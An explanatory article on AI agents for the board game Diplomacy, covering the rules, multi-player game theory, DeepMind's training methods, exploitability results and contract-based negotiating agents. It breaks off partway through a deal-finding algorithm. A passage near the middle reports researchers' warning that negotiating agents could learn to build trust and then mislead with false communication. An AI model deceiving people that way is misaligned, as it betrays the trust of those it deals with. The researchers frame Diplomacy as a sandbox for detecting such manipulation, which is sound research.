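# DeepMind's Diplomacy agents: negotiation, commitment and broken promises between AI players

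## The game of Diplomacy and why it tests cooperation

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player commands one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and tries to win control of most of the map. Players need allies to make progress, so they spend much of the game talking in private, but the rules allow them to break any promise.

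Researchers have written programs that play Diplomacy since the 1980s. In 2020, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published agents (programs that choose their own actions) that play the game without talking. In 2022, it published agents that make agreements, break them and punish each other for breaking them. That same year, Meta, the company behind Facebook, presented Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in English. Researchers use Diplomacy for this work because its players share some interests and have others that conflict, as in most real negotiations.

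### The rules

The board has 75 land and sea provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may keep as many armies and fleets as it owns supply centres, so capturing centres makes it stronger. Twelve centres belong to nobody at the start. Once players have taken those, they can gain centres only from each other. A player who owns 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, but the players can also agree to a draw. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) collected 156,468 human games, and about six in ten of them ended in a draw. Players commonly gang up on a leader to force one.

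Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. On each turn, the players talk, secretly write one order for each of their units, and then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold (stay and defend its province), move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, including a foreign one, in holding or moving. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units have equal strength, and only one may stand in a province. There are no dice, so the orders alone determine the result. The unit with the most support gets a contested province, and if two have equal support, neither moves, which players call a bounce. A unit that loses its province must retreat or leave the board.

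*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's first paper on the game, explains these rules with an example about Burgundy, a province that borders Paris, Munich and Marseilles. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont, next to Marseilles. If France orders Paris to Burgundy and the Munich army holds, France takes Burgundy. If Germany also orders Munich to Burgundy, the two armies are equally strong and both bounce. France can win the province by ordering Marseilles to support the move from Paris, which gives it two units against one. But an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, so if Italy orders Piedmont to Marseilles in the same turn, France and Germany are again one against one and both bounce.

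Italy gains no territory by this, since its army only matches the strength of the French one in Marseilles and stays in Piedmont. Germany benefits, because it could not have kept France out of Burgundy with its own army alone. Since all the orders are revealed together, Germany has to ask Italy for help before seeing what France does, and France has just as good a reason to offer Italy something for not attacking. Situations like this arise all over the board, and Anthony and colleagues describe the game as impossible to win without help from other players. Yet only one player can win outright, so allies know that their alliance may have to end.

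### Press, No-press and restricted press

Players call negotiation "press". In the standard version, Press Diplomacy, they talk privately before each round of moves, in another room or in a private chat. Some games allow only public announcements. In No-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages and can only read each other's moves. Programmers have added restricted press, in which players negotiate through a fixed set of formal messages. For example, a program playing France might send England a formula meaning "peace if Paris, Brest and Marseilles stay free of troops, otherwise war". Using fixed messages lets programmers work on bargaining without first getting a program to understand English.

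Players can communicate even without messages. A player can suggest an alliance by supporting a foreign unit unasked, or declare war by massing units on a border. Some games also accept impossible orders, which have no effect, and players use these as signals. For example, Russia can hint that France and England ought to be fighting by ordering an army in St Petersburg to support an English army from Paris to London, even though St Petersburg is much too far away to help.

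Such signals are a poor substitute for talk. Paquette and colleagues found that about one in seven support orders in human games went to a foreign unit, both in No-press games (14.7%) and in Press games (14.4%). Players who can talk do not offer help more often, but their help is more often effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. The share of foreign supports that were effective was 7.7% in No-press games, 12.1% with public announcements and 23.6% with private conversation. People choose which version they play, so some of this threefold difference may reflect the players rather than the talking. Still, the Burgundy example suggests why talk would matter, because support only works if both players have written matching orders for the same turn.

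Talk in Diplomacy is what economists call cheap talk, communication that neither directly affects the outcome nor binds the speaker. As Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, players may make any legal move whatever they said earlier, so conversation can affect the board only by changing which moves they choose. Players still have reason to listen because their interests sometimes coincide. If Italy also wants France kept out of Burgundy, its promise to Germany to attack Marseilles is believable, since Italy would want to keep it anyway. But if Italy has secretly settled with France, it can make the same promise to mislead Germany. Germany can't tell the two cases apart from the message alone, so it must judge from Italy's position and past conduct. It finds out whether Italy kept its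 promise when the orders become public, and can remember this later.

### What goes wrong with more than two players

Game-playing programs have had most of their famous successes in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Diplomacy lacks the mathematical properties that make these games comparatively safe to learn.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given forecast of what the other players will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Danny Loeb's *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers*, a treatise on his 1990s Diplomacy project at the University of Bordeaux, gives an example. An Italian fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea can protect either Naples or Tunis from a Turkish fleet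 in the Ionian Sea, which can attack either. If Italy guards Naples, Turkey should attack Tunis, but if Turkey attacks Tunis, Italy should guard Tunis. Turkey should then attack Naples, and Italy should return to guarding Naples, so no pair of fixed orders is stable. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Suppose the two centres are worth the same and Italy guards Naples with probability *p*. An attack on Naples then succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and an attack on Tunis with probability *p*, and Italy does best to make these equal, at *p* = ½.

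Italy is now guaranteed to keep both centres half the time, whatever Turkey does. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game always provides this kind of guarantee, so a program can compute the strategy in advance, at least approximately, and then use it against strangers.

But if an Austrian army in Apulia, next to Naples, supports the Turkish fleet, the attack on Naples has two units behind it and succeeds even when Italy guards the place, so a coin toss no longer protects Italy. Its safety depends on what Turkey and Austria have said to each other, which Italy cannot work out from the position of the pieces.

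Cooperation can also fail when there is more than one equilibrium. Suppose a French army sits in Belgium, and England and Germany each have one unit next door and would both gain from driving it out. England can move in with German support, or Germany can move in with English support. Both plans are equilibria, but the players have to follow the same one. If both attack, neither has support and France stays. If each supports an attack by the other, nobody attacks. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, where the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without losing anything. In Diplomacy, a player's best move depends on which plan the other player has in mind, so a program that excels among players who share its habits can do poorly among those who don't.

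Loeb traces the difficulty to the basic step in chess programs. The classical method, minimax, works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best move for White on White's turns and the worst move for White on Black's turns, so that every position gets a definite value. With a third player, this fails even in trivial games. In one version of Nim, A, B and C take turns removing any number of stones from one of two piles, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose the piles hold one stone and two stones, and it is A's turn. If A removes a whole pile, B removes the other and wins. If A takes a single stone from the larger pile, two single stones remain, so B must take one and C takes the last. A loses in every case but decides whether B or C wins, and that choice depends on A's feelings about them, not on the position.

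Loeb concluded from a rough calculation that such positions are normal. Imagine a large three-player game in which every position offers two moves, and let *a* be the chance that a position is a forced win for a particular player, the same for all three. The chance that a position is nobody's forced win is then 1 − 3*a*. This happens when neither move leads to a forced win for the player whose turn it is, and the two moves don't both lead to a forced win for the same opponent. The first condition has chance (1 − *a*)², from which we subtract 2*a*² for the cases that fail the second. Setting 1 − 3*a* equal to (1 − *a*)² − 2*a*² gives *a*² = *a*. Since *a* cannot be 1 for all three players at once, it must be 0, so practically no position in such a game has a forced winner. Real games are not random trees of this kind, but the argument shows how special the two-player case is.

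The number of players also changes who a mistake can hurt. In a two-player game, an opponent's mistake can only help you. With three players, A's mistake may let B win and ruin C, who did nothing wrong. C therefore has a reason to warn A, who may wonder whether the warning is honest. Loeb concludes that negotiation is part of any game with more than two players, whether or not the rules mention it.

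A program had already beaten human experts at poker with more than two players when Anthony and colleagues wrote, but they argue that poker is a milder case of a many-player game than Diplomacy. Poker players often fold early, until only two are left in the hand, and the rules forbid collusion. Diplomacy rarely comes down to two players, and collusion is central to the game.

### The size of the game and the role of learning

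Diplomacy is also too large to search completely. Loeb cites a count of more than four quadrillion different openings, compared with 20 in chess. Anthony and colleagues estimate from human games that a turn has between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders, while a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. They estimate the size of the complete tree of possible games at about 10^900, compared with 10^123 for chess. A chess program can look several moves ahead, but Loeb found that a Diplomacy program could not examine even all the possibilities of the current turn.

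Modern agents get around this with two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible action in a position. For the French player in the Burgundy example, it might give a high probability to the move from Paris with support from Marseilles, a low one to holding, and almost none to marching away. A value network estimates each player's chance of winning from a position. With both, a program can consider a few plausible orders out of an astronomical number and judge the resulting board without following the game to its end.

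The networks can learn from records of human games or by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, self-play often has theoretical backing. Done properly, it leads towards an equilibrium, and the guarantee then holds against human opponents too. Self-play has no such backing in Diplomacy, and Loeb saw a further problem long before anyone trained a network on the game. If a program trusts players who give good advice, and judges advice by comparing it with the moves it would have chosen itself, it will find copies of itself remarkably trustworthy and ally with them. He therefore wanted test games between programs written by different people using entirely different techniques.

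### Programs before 2019

For three decades, programmers wrote the rules of play by hand. In the 1980s the board game publisher Avalon Hill sold a computer version, which David Norman describes as easy to beat in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project*. The first serious attempt was Diplomat, which Kraus and Lehmann of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem presented in *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (1988). It could make proposals to other powers, evaluate the ones it received, and choose intermediate goals that it then explained to possible allies or hid from them. Their later account, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), calls keeping or breaking promises an essential part of good play and reports that Diplomat consistently played better than humans. Loeb also thought highly of Diplomat, but his remarks on testing are a reason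 for caution. An average player wins only one game in seven, so confirming an improvement takes three or four times as many games as in a two-player contest, and human opponents have prejudices about computers. In 2022, Kramár and colleagues judged that most of the hand-written programs played far worse than people, with or without communication.

Loeb's own program, the Bordeaux Diplomat, combined a strategic core, which searched for good moves for every country without being told which one it was playing, with a negotiator that dealt with the other players. Treaties restricted the search by ruling out certain provinces and requiring or forbidding certain moves. The core on its own survived well but rarely won.

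In 2002 a group of programmers started DAIDE, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, a common server and message language that let programs by different authors play each other. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* arranges negotiation in levels. Level 0 allows no messages, level 10 adds peace and alliances, level 20 proposals for particular orders, and level 40 the division of supply centres, with further levels up to explanations at level 130. Norman told Diplomacy World, a magazine for players, that nine authors had produced ten programs for DAIDE. He wrote one of them, DumbBot, in two days. It values each province and sends units towards the valuable ones, and it sometimes beat far more elaborate programs. The best of the ten was Albert, by Jason van Hal, which estimated how likely orders were to succeed and built up trust between powers even without messages.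 Norman found a No-press game against six Alberts very difficult. Albert could also negotiate a little, and *Coding Press*, van Hal's programming notes, treats a peace agreement as the basic first step in a relationship. D-Brane, which Dave de Jonge developed in the 2010s, relied on a systematic search that discards unpromising branches early.

Negotiation gave these early programs little advantage. Ribeiro, Mariano and Seabra Lopes (2009) surveyed the field in *DarkBlade* and noted that few programs used even level 10, the lowest level that allows any communication. One that did, Diplominator, finished slightly behind DumbBot when it kept silent and slightly ahead when it could propose peace, but its author had tested it against no other opponent. Loeb had already suggested a likely cause, writing that negotiation depends on sound strategy because a program that misjudges positions cannot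 tell what to ask for or what an offer is worth. The hand-written programs judged positions badly. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet, a neural network that imitates human moves. It judged positions better and beat Albert without exchanging any messages.

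## DeepMind's agent that plays without communication

DeepMind's first Diplomacy agent built on DipNet, a network that Paquette and colleagues had trained to imitate human players. Paquette's group then tried to improve DipNet with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward, but they got no clear gain. At DeepMind, Anthony and colleagues found a training method that worked, and their agents beat DipNet by a wide margin.

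### DipNet

DipNet takes as input the current position and the orders from the last round of moves, which give clues about who is working with whom. It keeps a list of numbers for each province and repeatedly blends each list with those of the neighbouring provinces, so that information spreads across the map. The network does this 16 times, though Paquette and colleagues saw no improvement beyond eight, perhaps because eight steps already connect the most distant places on the board.

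A second part of the network then writes the orders, one unit at a time. Each choice depends on the orders already written, because an army in Marseilles can usefully support a move from Paris only if the unit in Paris makes that move. On games held back from training, DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it was given the player's earlier orders from the same turn, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions of them. It got a player's complete set of orders right 23.5% of the time.

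Researchers usually compare Diplomacy agents in 1v6 games, where one agent plays against six copies of another. If the two are equally strong, the single agent scores one seventh, about 14.3%. A single DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, a hand-written agent, while a single Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets.

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet through about a million steps of self-play with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turns out better than a value network predicted. The agent earned rewards for capturing supply centres and for the final result. Its rating on TrueSkill, a system for games with many players, did not change significantly, going from 28.1 to 27.4. In games with one agent against six, an original DipNet won 6.2% of games against retrained ones, while a retrained DipNet won 14.0% against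 originals. Retraining had made a group of these agents harder for an original DipNet to beat, without making a single agent much better against a group of originals.

Self-play had also damaged the agents' cooperation. The retrained agents supported foreign units slightly more often, but the share of these supports that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Paquette and colleagues thought this was probably their most interesting result. The network had learned from people how to coordinate with other powers, and self-play seemed to weaken that skill. They compared this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Simple reinforcement learning methods tend not to learn to cooperate in that game either.

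Anthony and colleagues tried A2C again with their own network. Its results against the imitation agent improved for about three million steps and then slowly got worse.

### Sampled Best Response

DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero had learned differently, by policy iteration. A search finds better moves than the policy network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. The next search then starts from the improved network. But AlphaZero's search needs players to take turns and works with at most hundreds of possible moves. Diplomacy meets neither condition, so Anthony and colleagues needed a different search.

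Their solution, Sampled Best Response, estimates which orders do best against a forecast of the other players' orders. For a given player and position, it works as follows:

1. Draw a few complete sets of orders for the six other players from a policy network that serves as the forecast.
2. Draw a number of candidate sets of orders for the player's own units, again from a policy network.
3. Combine every candidate with every forecast, apply the rules to find the resulting position, and let the value network estimate the player's chances there.
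4. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the candidate with the highest average.

If there are *B* forecasts, *b*₁ to *b*_B, and *v*(*c*, *b*) is the value network's estimate after the player orders *c* and the others order *b*, the score of a candidate is

Q(*c*) = [*v*(*c*, *b*₁) + … + *v*(*c*, *b*_B)] / *B*.

In this version of the Burgundy example, the French player has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and Spain, a supply centre next to Marseilles, is empty. The policy network proposes three candidates. In one forecast, the German army in Munich and the Italian army in Piedmont both hold. In the other, the German army attacks Burgundy and the Italian army attacks Marseilles. The table gives invented estimates of France's chance of winning.

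| French orders | Neighbours hold | Neighbours attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles supports | 20% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Marseilles to Burgundy, Paris supports | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles to Spain | 26% | 6% | 16% |

Moving the army from Marseilles to Spain is the best plan if the neighbours stay put, since France then gains both Spain and Burgundy. If they attack, Italy moves into the empty Marseilles and France fails to take Burgundy. Keeping the army in Marseilles to support the move to Burgundy is the safest choice and has the best average result, so France does that.

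The program tests every candidate against the same forecasts. If it had tested the Spanish plan only against quiet neighbours and the supported attack only against hostile ones, it would have compared 26% with 15%, and the Spanish plan would have looked better because it got the easier forecast. Chance still affects the choice. If both forecasts had happened to show quiet neighbours, France would have gone to Spain, so the same position can lead to different orders.

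Sampled Best Response approximates a true best response in three ways. It looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value network to estimate everything after that. It considers only the candidate moves it has sampled, so it cannot find a strong move that the policy network never generates. It also averages over a few forecasts of the other players' moves instead of all the moves they might make.

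During training, Anthony and colleagues used 16 candidates and only two forecasts. One reviewer of their paper doubted that this was enough, because larger samples had come closer to equilibrium in their experiments with a much smaller game. The reviewer also noted that they had not tried other numbers in Diplomacy.

The method has no step for influencing the other players. France takes the forecast of Italy's orders as given and looks for the best response to it. Helping Italy now might earn Italian help later, but France can take this into account only if the value network rates the resulting position more highly.

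### The training loop

Training starts with a policy network and a value network that imitate the human games. In each round, agents that choose their orders by Sampled Best Response play many games against each other. The policy network then learns to predict those orders, and the value network learns to predict how the games ended. Sampled Best Response uses the new networks in the next round.

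Because the agents have no way to agree on a draw, the training program ends games at random, with a 5% chance each year once two years have passed. A win is worth one point. If the game stops early, each player gets a fraction of a point equal to its share of the supply centres, so an agent benefits from surviving even when it has no hope of winning.

People sometimes abandon online games, leaving their units to hold until the end, and the imitation network learned to hold in the same way from the human games it was trained on. In some games against an opponent that chose orders at random, it held with every unit for turn after turn and failed to win before the time limit. Anthony and colleagues write that the search easily corrects this.

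The training loop does not specify whose moves the search should forecast. In the simplest version, iterated best response (IBR), the latest policy network provides the forecasts. Each round of agents learns to beat the one before, so training may cycle through the same strategies.

Anthony and colleagues studied this in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides coins between several fields. Whoever puts the most coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. Suppose two players each have ten coins to divide between three fields. Dividing them 4, 3, 3 loses to 5, 4, 1, which wins the first two fields. That division loses to 6, 2, 2, which wins the first and last fields, and 6, 2, 2 loses to 4, 3, 3. A player who always answers the opponent's latest choice can cycle through these three divisions forever. In the experiments, every round of exact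 iterated best response produced a strategy that a well-chosen reply could beat every time.

Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, avoids this by choosing the best reply to the average of the opponents' past play. After one full cycle, the player faces an equal mix of the three divisions. The best reply is now 0, 5, 5, which gives up the first field and beats all three. The division 1, 6, 3 beats 0, 5, 5, but 0, 5, 5 also becomes part of the average, so later replies have to allow for it. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

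The theoretical guarantees are weaker with more players. Anthony and colleagues proved that an idealised form of fictitious play, in which players adjust their strategies continuously, leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that, averaged over the history of play, no player could have done better by sticking to one fixed strategy.

The proof compares what a player has earned with what the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned by the same moment. A player using fictitious play always plays the strategy that is currently best in hindsight, so both totals grow at the same rate. The gap between them after time *T*, called regret, therefore stays below some constant, and the average regret, the gap divided by *T*, shrinks to zero. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, and the proof does not cover neural networks learning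 from samples, so the proof gives a reason to try averaging in Diplomacy but does not guarantee that averaging will work.

Anthony and colleagues built two versions of Fictitious Play Policy Iteration (FPPI). FPPI-1 trains one network to imitate the average of all the best responses so far. For each training game, the program picks a past round at random and recreates that round's players from saved copies of the networks. As a result, the network keeps imitating early, weak play long after better play is available.

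Averaging also loses the coordination between countries' moves. Suppose that to drive the French army out of Belgium, England attacked with German support in half of the past rounds, and Germany attacked with English support in the other half. A network that predicts each country separately gives each an even chance of attacking or supporting. Half of its forecasts then have both countries attacking or both supporting, which never happened.

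FPPI-2 avoids both problems. Its networks learn only the latest best response, and the program saves a copy of them in each round. To predict the opponents' moves, it picks one saved copy at random and uses it to choose orders for all six, so their plans match. The candidate moves and value estimates can still come from the newest networks. In the main experiments with FPPI-2 and IBR, half of the candidates came from the newest policy network and half from the original network trained to imitate human players.

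### Results against other programs

In the version of Anthony and colleagues' paper that the conference reviewers read, one FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, and one DipNet scored 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents. The conference version revises these figures to 20.4% and 1.4% and adds games against Albert. A win is worth one point, which the survivors share if a game is still going after about 80 game years. The table gives the conference version's average scores for one agent against six others.

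| Single agent | Six DipNets | Six IBR | Six FPPI-2 | Six Alberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 42.0% |
| FPPI-1 | 30.1% | 7.0% | 6.1% | 64.5% |
| IBR | 23.3% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| FPPI-2 | 20.4% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Albert | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

A single FPPI-2 agent playing against DipNets gets less than one and a half times an equal share, while a single DipNet playing against FPPI-2 agents gets about a tenth of an equal share. Anthony and colleagues relate such games to the question in evolutionary biology of whether a few newcomers with a different strategy could spread through a population. DipNet would have almost no chance of spreading among FPPI-2 agents.

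Anthony and colleagues added matches against Albert because a reviewer had objected to the comparison with DipNet. Training begins by computing a best response to a network that learned from the same human games as DipNet, so the new agents would be expected to beat DipNet. The reviewer compared this to rock-paper-scissors. If DipNet tended to play rock, training would teach the new agent to play paper, which beats rock without being a stronger move. Albert was built without those games or neural networks, and the new agents beat it much more often than DipNet did, even allowing for the matches' margin of error of five percentage points. The reviewer found this convincing.

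Anthony and colleagues describe FPPI-2 as their most successful method, and it did best against Albert and against the other agents trained by policy iteration. Against DipNets, which imitate human players, FPPI-1 did considerably better, with 30.1%. The agents' results against DipNet also stopped improving quite early in training, while their results against a mixture of 15 fully trained agents kept rising.

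The choice of candidate moves appears to matter here. Anthony and colleagues trained many variants and list the results in an appendix. Variants that drew all their candidates from the imitation network scored between 24.7% and 27.3% against six DipNets. Those that drew all their candidates from the newest network scored between 13.2% and 14.3%, no better than another DipNet would have, even though a lone DipNet did very badly against six of these variants. Anthony and colleagues suggest that candidates from the imitation network keep an agent's style close enough to DipNet's for the agent to do well alongside it.

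Even agents trained by the same method did slightly better with partners from their own training run. When one FPPI-2 agent played six from a different run, it scored 13.5% instead of 14.3%. Anthony and colleagues explain that the six had an advantage because they had mostly trained with each other. Loeb had warned about this kind of effect when he asked for tests between independently written programs.

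The trained agents also supported foreign units in holding their ground much less often than the imitation network did, and supported foreign attacks much more often. Anthony and colleagues counted two powers as in conflict if either one moved against the other's units or supply centres. By this measure, both training methods made neighbouring powers less peaceful, A2C more so than policy iteration. Under policy iteration, peace or conflict between two powers in one turn predicted their relations in the next turn as well as it had with the imitation network. This was not true under A2C.

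### Steady improvement

An agent can beat its previous version without improving overall, as the circle in Colonel Blotto shows. Anthony and colleagues therefore saved copies of the networks throughout a training run and played them against each other. In 1v6 games, nearly every copy beat all the earlier ones. The fourth FPPI-2 copy they examined also beat its predecessors, but with a strategy that could be exploited, and every later copy beat it by an unusually large margin.

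DeepMind also analysed an imaginary contest in which each of the seven players nominates a saved copy of the agent to play on its behalf, and computed an equilibrium for players who usually, but not always, make the best choice. Most of the weight fell on the most recent copy each time, which is good evidence that the agent improved within a run. If training had cycled between strategies without improving, the players would have spread their nominations over many copies.

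This was true even of iterated best response, which learns only to beat its immediate predecessor. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in Sampled Best Response. An exact best response is usually a single, predictable choice, while repeated sampling produces a mixture of good replies, which the network learns to imitate. Their experiments with Colonel Blotto support this explanation. Exact iterated best response made no progress, but the sampled version ended up about as close to equilibrium as some forms of fictitious play.

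### Exploiting the agents

An agent's exploitability is the margin by which the best possible opponent would beat copies of it. Nobody can compute the best possible Diplomacy opponent, so Anthony and colleagues used Sampled Best Response to look for a good one. This exploiter could use the policy and value networks of the agent it was playing against. The strongest exploiters won 48% of their games against six copies of a trained agent, more than three times the one-in-seven share that equal players would win.

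This is only a lower bound. The reviewer who had asked for the games against Albert suggested training a new agent to beat six fixed copies, which would probably find bigger weaknesses. The reviewer also noticed that the imitation network sometimes looked less exploitable than the trained agents. Anthony and colleagues caution that their value network was less accurate for games with the imitation network, so their attacks on it may have been weaker.

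Human opponents could not look inside the networks, but people had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. Anthony and colleagues therefore built a second exploiter that sees only a few samples of its victims' play and takes its candidate moves and value estimates from other networks. With two samples per turn, it did about 7 percentage points better than an equal share against FPPI-2 and 19 points better against FPPI-1. Training reduced this kind of exploitability, but the strongest exploit changed little. Low exploitability does not prove skill, because agents that all played prearranged moves and united against anyone who departed from them would also be hard to exploit.

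Part of the weakness came from predictability. A setting called temperature controls how often a network picks less likely orders over its most likely ones. The agents played their matches at a low temperature of 0.1, but all of them were hardest to exploit at 0.5, where their play varied more. An Italian player guarding Naples and Tunis with one fleet needs to vary their orders in the same way, so that opponents can't predict which one the fleet will defend.

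Anthony and colleagues did not test any of these agents against people. They used DipNet as a rough stand-in for human play, but it correctly predicts less than a quarter of people's complete turns and does not adapt to an opponent from one game to the next. They wrote that even in No-press Diplomacy, programs were still far weaker than human players, and left open what it would take to close the gap. Gray, Lerer and colleagues at Meta soon offered an answer in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2021), combining imitation of people with a one-turn search during play.

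### The warning about manipulation

Anthony and colleagues ended their paper with a statement on its possible effects on society. They thought the training method might help with business or logistics problems that can be simulated accurately, such as controlling fleets of vehicles. They considered it unlikely that anyone could reduce a real situation to something as abstract as Diplomacy, because their algorithms assume known rules and a full view of the board between turns.

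Anthony and colleagues were more concerned about what others might build next. They argued that a good Diplomacy player has to make its dealings with each of the others benefit both sides wherever possible, although it could often gain by exploiting the trust this creates. Once agents can talk, they can learn to build trust and then use it to mislead. Anthony and colleagues warned that their work "may facilitate the development of manipulative agents that use false communication".

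The 2020 agents could not send messages, so the experiments provide no evidence about how likely this is. Anthony and colleagues proposed using games like Diplomacy as a sandbox for studying how manipulation arises and how to detect it, so that researchers know how to prevent it in real applications. Diplomacy suits this because every turn ends with public orders, which researchers can compare with each player's promises. DeepMind put part of the proposal into practice in 2022 with negotiating agents that build on the networks from the 2020 work.

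## DeepMind's negotiators with binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues gave DeepMind's silent agents a way to make agreements by combining the networks from Anthony and colleagues with a program that negotiates before each turn. The agents offer each other formal contracts about their next moves rather than using ordinary language. In the first set of experiments, they always keep these contracts.

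### Contracts

An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. Suppose France and Germany are negotiating, and call the sets of actions open to them *A*_F and *A*_G. A contract *D* is a pair of smaller sets,

*D* = (*R*_F, *R*_G),

where *R*_F contains the actions France may still take and *R*_G contains the actions Germany may still take. France breaks the contract if it takes an action that belongs to *A*_F but not to *R*_F. The agents' contracts cover only the coming turn.

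A contract can restrict a few of each player's orders or all of them. In an example from Kramár and colleagues, one player promises to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and not to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, while the other promises to move from Brest to Gascony. Both may do what they like with their other units. The strictest contracts allow each player only one action, which fixes the orders for all of its units.

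To make a policy network obey a contract, the program masks the forbidden actions. It sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to one. If π(*a*) is the probability that France's network gives to action *a*, the masked probability is

π^R(*a*) = π(*a*) / (sum of π(*a*′) over all *a*′ in *R*_F) if *a* is in *R*_F, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the network assigns a 50% probability to attacking Munich, 30% to moving into Burgundy and 20% to holding. If a contract with Germany forbids the attack, the other two probabilities become 60% and 40%. The network needs no retraining, because masking out the attack does not change the relative probabilities of the remaining actions.

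France chooses its orders by Sampled Best Response, as the silent agents do, but it draws its own candidate orders from its masked policy and Germany's likely orders from Germany's masked policy. A contract therefore limits France's own orders, but it also lets France stop preparing for attacks that Germany has agreed not to make.

### Two ways of reaching an agreement

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols (sets of rules for negotiating). In the Mutual Proposal protocol, any two players have only one possible contract, which takes effect if both offer it. For Diplomacy, they used a peace contract. A player violates the peace if one of its units tries to move into a province that the other player occupies, tries to enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or helps any unit do these things. A player can make peace with several others at once, and must then choose an action that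 all of its contracts allow.

Peace contracts rule out attacks but can't arrange cooperation. Burgundy is not a supply centre, so if it is empty, France and Germany can both try to move there and bounce without breaking a peace contract. Germany also can't use a peace contract to get Italy to attack Marseilles, which was the help it needed in the first Burgundy example.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, players can agree on what they will do. Each player can offer one contract to each of the other six, so it may have up to twelve to consider, six it offered and six it received. Each player then chooses one, and a contract takes effect only if both parties chose it. In the experiments, a contract specifies every order that both players will write. Seven players can make at most three contracts in a turn, so at least one player always has no contract.

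Suppose France offers to take Burgundy with German support, and Germany offers to take it with French support. If each chooses its own offer, neither contract takes effect, even though both players might prefer either contract to no agreement. Kramár and colleagues therefore let a player mark both of the contracts it could make with a partner as acceptable. If both players do so but prefer different contracts, the program picks one at random.

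Players compete for partners under this protocol. Germany can choose only one contract, so a French offer that mostly benefits France will probably lose to a better one from Italy. France has to work out what Germany is likely to accept.

### Deciding whether to offer peace

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, an agent has to answer one question about each other player: would peace with this player improve its chance of winning? Kramár and colleagues call their method for answering it Restriction Simulation Sampling. France uses it as follows when it considers peace with Germany:

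1. Draw a number of possible next turns, taking every player's orders from its unmasked policy network.
2. Apply the rules to each one, let the value network estimate France's chance of winning from the resulting position, and average the estimates.
3. Go back to the same simulated turns and replace any French or German orders that would violate the peace with new ones that respect it.
4. Average France's chances again, and offer peace if the second average is higher.

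The table shows four simulated turns with invented estimates of France's chance of winning.

| Simulated turn | No contract | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks the other | 16% | 16% |
| Germany attacks France | 10% | 15% |
| France attacks Germany | 20% | 17% |
| Neither attacks the other | 14% | 14% |
| Average | 15% | 15.5% |

France gains more from being safe than it loses by giving up its own attack, so it offers peace. Germany makes the same calculation for itself, and they have a contract only if both expect to gain.

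Reusing the simulated turns makes the comparison more accurate. In the two turns without an attack, the contract changes nothing, and the program correctly records no difference. If it had drawn four new turns to estimate the value of peace, chance alone could easily have shifted the result by more than half a percentage point, and France might have made the wrong decision.

The method also simplifies the problem by considering each partner separately and assuming that nobody else makes peace that turn. For example, peace with Germany might help France only if Italy and Austria stay at war, but France doesn't consider that those two may be agreeing to peace at the same time.

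### Finding a deal to propose

Propose-Choose is harder for an agent because it has to invent the contract. Any French action can be combined with any German action to form a contract, so there are far too many to check. Kramár and colleagues' algorithm for this protocol, Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, checks only a small selection of them.

France first draws many candidate actions for itself and many for Germany from their policy networks. It scores each action by adding France's estimated chance of winning to a weighted version of Germany's, and keeps the best few for each side. The weighting stops the algorithm from considering only moves that suit France, and adjusts for differences in strength. If France has a 30% chance of winning without a deal and Germany has 5%, the formula multiplies Germany's chance by six to put both on the same scale, then by a number between zero and one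 that sets how much France weighs Germany's interests.

France then combines every remaining French action with every remaining German one. Ten of each would make 100 possible contracts. For each contract, the program simulates the next turn several times, with the French and German orders fixed and the other five players' orders drawn from their networks. It also estimates both partners' chances of winning.

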